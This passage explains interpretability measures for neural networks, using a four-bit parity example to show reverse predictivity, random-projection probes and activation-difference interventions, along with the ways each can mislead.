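The four-bit example shows why the ceiling matters. The layer from an earlier section has one neuron for each of the 16 sign patterns, and its 15 non-constant parities each explain 1/15 of the variance. The reverse predictivity of the training label is therefore only 0.067, but this is the ceiling because all 15 principal components are equally large. An untrained ReLU layer would score about 5 × 10⁻⁹, since the degree-4 part of its variance is spread over 3.9 million parities. Reverse predictivity is therefore far higher for the trained layer than for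 an untrained one, but it is the same for the training label and the other 14 parities.

A network may have learned a label even if the label's score is low. Kutluozen and colleagues note that their measures underrate labels stored in low-variance directions or along curves. The network that Lampinen and colleagues studied relied on parity even though parity explained about 5% of a layer's variance.

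Fixed random projections give a related measure without fitting any probe, so any change in it during training has to come from the network. When activations are projected onto a random direction, the label explains, on average, a share of the projection's variance roughly equal to the reverse predictivity. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, tracked 256 such projections during training and compared them with how difficult each example was for the final network. In a task that estimates the orientation of surfaces in photographs, the average squared correlation rose from 0.018 to 0.026.

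### Changing the activations

None of these measures shows that the network uses the label. To test that, an experimenter can intervene on the probed direction and see whether the output changes. For example, Lampinen and colleagues added the average difference in activations between the label's two values to their parity network's activations.

Suppose the output weights on the 16 pattern neurons compute x₁x₂x₃x₄ exactly. Adding a parity's average activation difference (its +1 mean minus its −1 mean) to the layer changes the output by twice that parity's correlation with the output. The change is 2 for the training label, which turns an answer of −1 into +1, and 0 for each of the 14 related parities. This intervention can therefore distinguish the label from its relatives, even though all 15 differences have the same length and all 15 probes are perfect.

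In the last hidden layer, the output weights determine this result in advance. The test is more informative in earlier layers, where later neurons may or may not use the direction.

Interventions can also give misleading results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two units that each copy the same input bit, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting one unit to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the bit. So even if an intervention has no effect, the network may still be using the direction through a redundant path. An artificial change can also activate paths that the network does not normally use, which can make an unused direction appear to matter. To guard against this, the experimenter should repeat the intervention with changes of equal length along the directions of the control parities.
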